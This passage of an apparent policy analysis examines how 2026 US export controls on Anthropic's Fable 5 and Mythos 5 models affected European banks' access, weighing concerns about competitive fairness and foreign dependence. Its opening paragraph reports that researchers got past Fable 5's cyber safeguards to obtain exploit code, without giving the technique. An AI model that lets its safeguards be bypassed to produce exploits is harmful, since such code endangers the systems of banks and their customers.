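Researchers at Amazon prompted the order by reporting that they had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) plays down the finding, reporting that every older, weaker model the company tried could produce the same demonstration. The company complained that a narrow bypass was no reason to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people.

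Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, and the government has not published its own evidence. Reuters reported that officials feared military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere could misuse such models. That fear does not depend on whether the Amazon finding was minor, but it is hard to see how it applies to a supervised bank in Frankfurt.

The order restricted access by nationality alone. It excluded a German bank even if its security was excellent, and its wording also excluded a German engineer at JPMorgan in New York. When Nagel complained of unequal conditions in April, Anthropic was choosing organisations one by one. A rule based on citizenship is a clearer example of unequal conditions, because a bank can't gain access by improving its security. In practice, American banks also lost Mythos 5, so the order gave them no lead for the first two weeks.

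### What came back, and for whom

Access became unequal again on 26 June, when the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of American cyber defenders and infrastructure providers while Fable 5 remained unavailable (Fortune, 2026). The group had about 100 members, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026).

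The trouble had started with a way around the cyber safeguards on the version on general sale. Mythos 5, the version without those safeguards, came back first because officials could approve each of its users, which they could not do with the other version.

On 30 June the government lifted its export controls on both models. Fable 5 became available worldwide again on 1 July, 19 days after the order, with a new classifier that blocked the Amazon researchers' technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also blocked harmless programming requests more often. Mythos 5 remained available only to the American organisations, and Anthropic said it was still working with the government to widen access to its other domestic and foreign partners.

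| Date in 2026 | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anyone | Glasswing members |
| 12 June | Nobody | Nobody |
| 26 June | Nobody | About 100 American organisations, as Anthropic restored their access |
| 1 July | Anyone | The approved American organisations |
| 14 July | Anyone | Those, and the first organisations abroad |
| 10 September | Anyone | Those, and the EU's cybersecurity agency |

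Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed in return to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. He said his department could restore the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, according to DW.

Even with the export controls gone, a foreign bank still needed Washington's approval, apparently because Anthropic had agreed to cooperate on who got the model. For the bank, the result was much the same as a ban, and nobody had published the criteria for approval. Without a published standard, such as a security test, a bank couldn't tell what to fix and could only ask how the talks between Anthropic and Washington were going. Anthropic itself called for a durable, transparent process so that defenders would know where they stood.

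### British banks in July

Britain is outside the EU, but its banks are the best-documented example of European lenders' access to Mythos over the summer. Harriet Rees, chief information officer of Starling Bank and the finance ministry's "AI champion" for the sector, said in July that very few banks in Britain had the model. Most of those were the British operations of American lenders, according to Seers in *UK banks' lack of Mythos access a wake-up call*. The week before, the chief executive of one of the country's largest banks had said that big British lenders still had no timeline for access, almost three months after Anthropic had promised it to them within a week.

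This supports Nagel's argument better than any evidence he had in April. American and British banks in London compete for many of the same corporate clients, and British authorities oversee both. If an American bank has the model because its parent company is American, its advantage has little to do with how well it runs its British business. Nobody has shown that any bank won clients this way.

On 14 July, Anthropic told Reuters for the same article that it had begun giving Mythos 5 to organisations outside the United States. It did not say how many, in which countries, or whether any were banks. This is compatible with Rees's complaint, since a power company in one country may have received the model while banks in another waited.

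Andrew Bailey of the Bank of England asked the United States in a speech that evening to take a more cooperative approach to the risks of such models. He argued that no country can isolate itself when systems cross borders. This matters in banking because an American bank that has patched all its own software still sends payments to European banks that may not have patched theirs.

Rees concluded instead that Britain should rely less on the Americans, whom Bailey was asking to share control. She wanted Britain to build its own infrastructure and models, and in the meantime to form ties with AI companies in countries such as France and China.

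### The EU's cybersecurity agency

ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was the first EU body to get Mythos 5. European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier confirmed on 10 September that ENISA had access and was testing the model, according to AFP's *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). ENISA already had OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra.

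BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) notes that the talks took five months. They had seemed close to success as early as 1 June, when Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that Anthropic had decided to let ENISA into Project Glasswing and had told the Commission over the weekend. The export order came eleven days later. It probably explains much of the wait that followed, although neither Anthropic nor the Commission seems to have said so.

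ENISA's access did not give any bank direct access. The agency can learn what Mythos 5 finds easily and what it misses, and can warn companies and national authorities. It would need Deutsche Bank's code to find the flaws in that bank's payment software, and no one has announced that it will test banks' systems. ENISA would be a natural choice to test them if the Commission revived its spring idea of outside testing. But the agency serves 27 countries and many industries, and would need far more staff and computing time to test the 110 banks the ECB supervises directly.

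### Lagarde on the switch

Lagarde praised Anthropic in April for holding the model back, but by the autumn she was more worried that others could withhold it. In a speech in Vienna in mid-September, she said that cutting off Europe's access to AI, or changing the terms, would soon hit every sector at once. Such a move could become leverage in negotiations over tariffs or digital taxes, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Europe must build own AI or risk getting cut off*.

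She applied the argument to finance on 1 October, when she opened the annual conference of the ESRB, which she chairs. In the speech, the ECB's *Where AI risks meet* (2026), she asked her audience to imagine that almost every institution relied on a few models or AI companies, with banks using them to adjust trading strategies or find weaknesses in their own systems. Bentzien (2026), in *EZB/Lagarde*, reports that losing access could then become a massive threat to financial stability.

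As an example, she cited Europe's abrupt loss of both models in June. The one with weaker cyber safeguards had come back only for organisations that the American government had vetted and approved, she said. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's account of the speech, control over access had been a hypothetical worry until that summer. She concluded that Europe had to develop its own AI and become an indispensable part of the AI supply chain, because otherwise somebody else could cut off its access to essential tools.

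Nagel complained in April that some banks had the model and their competitors did not. If Anthropic had done what he asked and given Mythos 5 to every relevant bank in the euro area on 9 June, the competitive distortion would have gone, but all of those banks would have lost the model on 12 June. Wider adoption of an American model by Europe's banks therefore reduces the problem Nagel raised but increases the exposure that concerns Lagarde.

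Nagel's and Lagarde's views are compatible, however. Nagel had warned in the same Rome speech about banks relying on the same few AI suppliers, and Lagarde had said in April that the world lacked a framework for governing such models. A bank could satisfy both of them by using several models from different countries. But in five months the subject had changed from fairness between banks to dependence on a foreign government, and Anthropic would settle only the fairness issue by admitting more banks.

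### How much damage a cut-off would do

Lagarde conceded that the June episode had caused no visible disruption to the financial system, but said the AI revolution was only beginning. The cut-off was also easy to absorb, because Anthropic's older models kept running and Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so hardly anyone can have built anything important on it. A cut-off after two years of daily use would be harder to absorb.

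Her two examples differ in how quickly the harm would arrive. If many banks used the same model to adjust their trading and suddenly lost access to it, they might all pull back from the market within hours. A bank that lost its tool for finding flaws would notice nothing that day, because its earlier repairs would still hold. It would fall behind only on the flaws it had yet to find.

That delay can still leave a bank open to attack. In the earlier example, a bank has a hidden flaw in its payment program, the attacker is ready on day 60, and the repair takes 20 days. With Mythos 5, the bank would find the flaw on day 30 and finish the repair on day 50. If a cut-off stops its search on day 20 and lasts 19 days, as Fable 5's did, the bank finds the flaw on day 49 and finishes the repair on day 69, nine days too late. One such bank would be a problem for its customers and its supervisor, but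 it would take many of them, or one very large one, to threaten the financial system.

Banks can prepare for this by making it easy to switch models. Marie-Jeanne Deverdun, Deutsche Bank's technology chief, said in October that the bank's internal AI platform lets it do so, according to Reuters' *AI cuts some Deutsche Bank corporate loan decisions to minutes*. In the example, a bank that could move its search to another capable model within a week would still finish on day 57. But this works only if the same order doesn't cover the replacement. OpenAI and Google are American companies too, so switching among these suppliers protects a bank against trouble at one of them but does little if the US government restricts them all.

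### Whether Europe could build its own

One objection to Lagarde's remedy is that European models would take years to build and might still be worse, and her own figures support it. The United States hosts 75% of the world's AI computing capacity and Europe 5%, according to Stan (2026), in *Lagarde*. She also said in Vienna that American organisations produced 59 notable models in 2025, Chinese ones 35, and France and Britain one each. Europe already has too few data centres to meet its own demand, and she expected that shortfall to grow more than sixfold within a decade on current trends.

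She answered that Europe needs models that are "good enough" for most tasks and run in its own data centres. If it had them, "the threat of being cut off loses its force". This is convincing for much of what banks do. A model that summarises loan applications need not be the best available, and a bank that had to switch to a slightly weaker one would lose little more than some time.

Security is harder, because how good a model needs to be depends on what attackers have. A European model that finds nine flaws in ten may not be good enough if criminals' models can find the tenth. If models keep improving as fast as they did in 2026, banks relying on a European model a year behind could face attackers with much better tools. That model would still be far better than having nothing during a cut-off.

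For the next few years, models that anyone can download may help European banks more than European ones do. A bank can run the Chinese model Kimi K3 on its own machines, where no foreign government can switch it off. If the bank distrusted the developer, it could keep the model on a network with no outside connection. But it would rely on China instead of America for the next version, with no guarantee of getting it.

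Lagarde's other proposal, that Europe hold a place in the supply chain that nobody can do without, doesn't require it to match American models. Europe already has such a place through ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines for printing the most advanced chips. A government has more reason not to cut off Europe's access to a model if Europe could withhold something that government needs. But Europe would have to be willing to carry out that threat over something as specific as banks' access to a security tool.

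### The position in December

As of 5 December, no euro-area bank, including Deutsche Bank, is publicly known to have access to Mythos 5 or its successor, Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic introduced in November. No one has published the terms on which a euro-area bank could get either model.

Some large euro-area banks may have access without having disclosed it. Anthropic has not named most of the organisations in its programme, and it has been giving Mythos 5 to users abroad since July. Banks are also discreet about their security tools. UBS and Standard Chartered, like Deutsche Bank, declined to comment on Mythos when S&P Global asked in the spring. But American chief executives told investors about their access within days of getting it, and a large euro-area bank would have had good reason to do the same after months of public complaints. It is therefore more likely than not that most of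 these banks still lack access.

Deverdun did not mention Mythos in her October interview. She called cyber risk her "number one priority" and said the bank was spending heavily to protect itself from new technologies and threats. Deutsche Bank plans to spend more than €2.5 billion on technology between 2026 and 2028, or about $0.9 billion a year, while JPMorgan has budgeted $20 billion for 2026 alone. The figures may not cover the same kinds of spending, and JPMorgan is a much bigger bank. Still, the size of the gap suggests that access to one model is a modest part of the difference between the two banks. A bank's own spending is also not a competitive distortion in Nagel's sense.

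On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. It had also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, to January. The pause does not directly affect banks that want Mythos 5 or 5.2, because Anthropic has never offered either to the general public. Fable 5 remains on sale.

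While the pause lasts, a bank outside the vetted group cannot count on getting even a filtered version of a new model. If Anthropic keeps giving new models to selected partners in the meantime, as it did with Mythos Preview in April, who is in that group will matter more than it did when a public version followed within two months.
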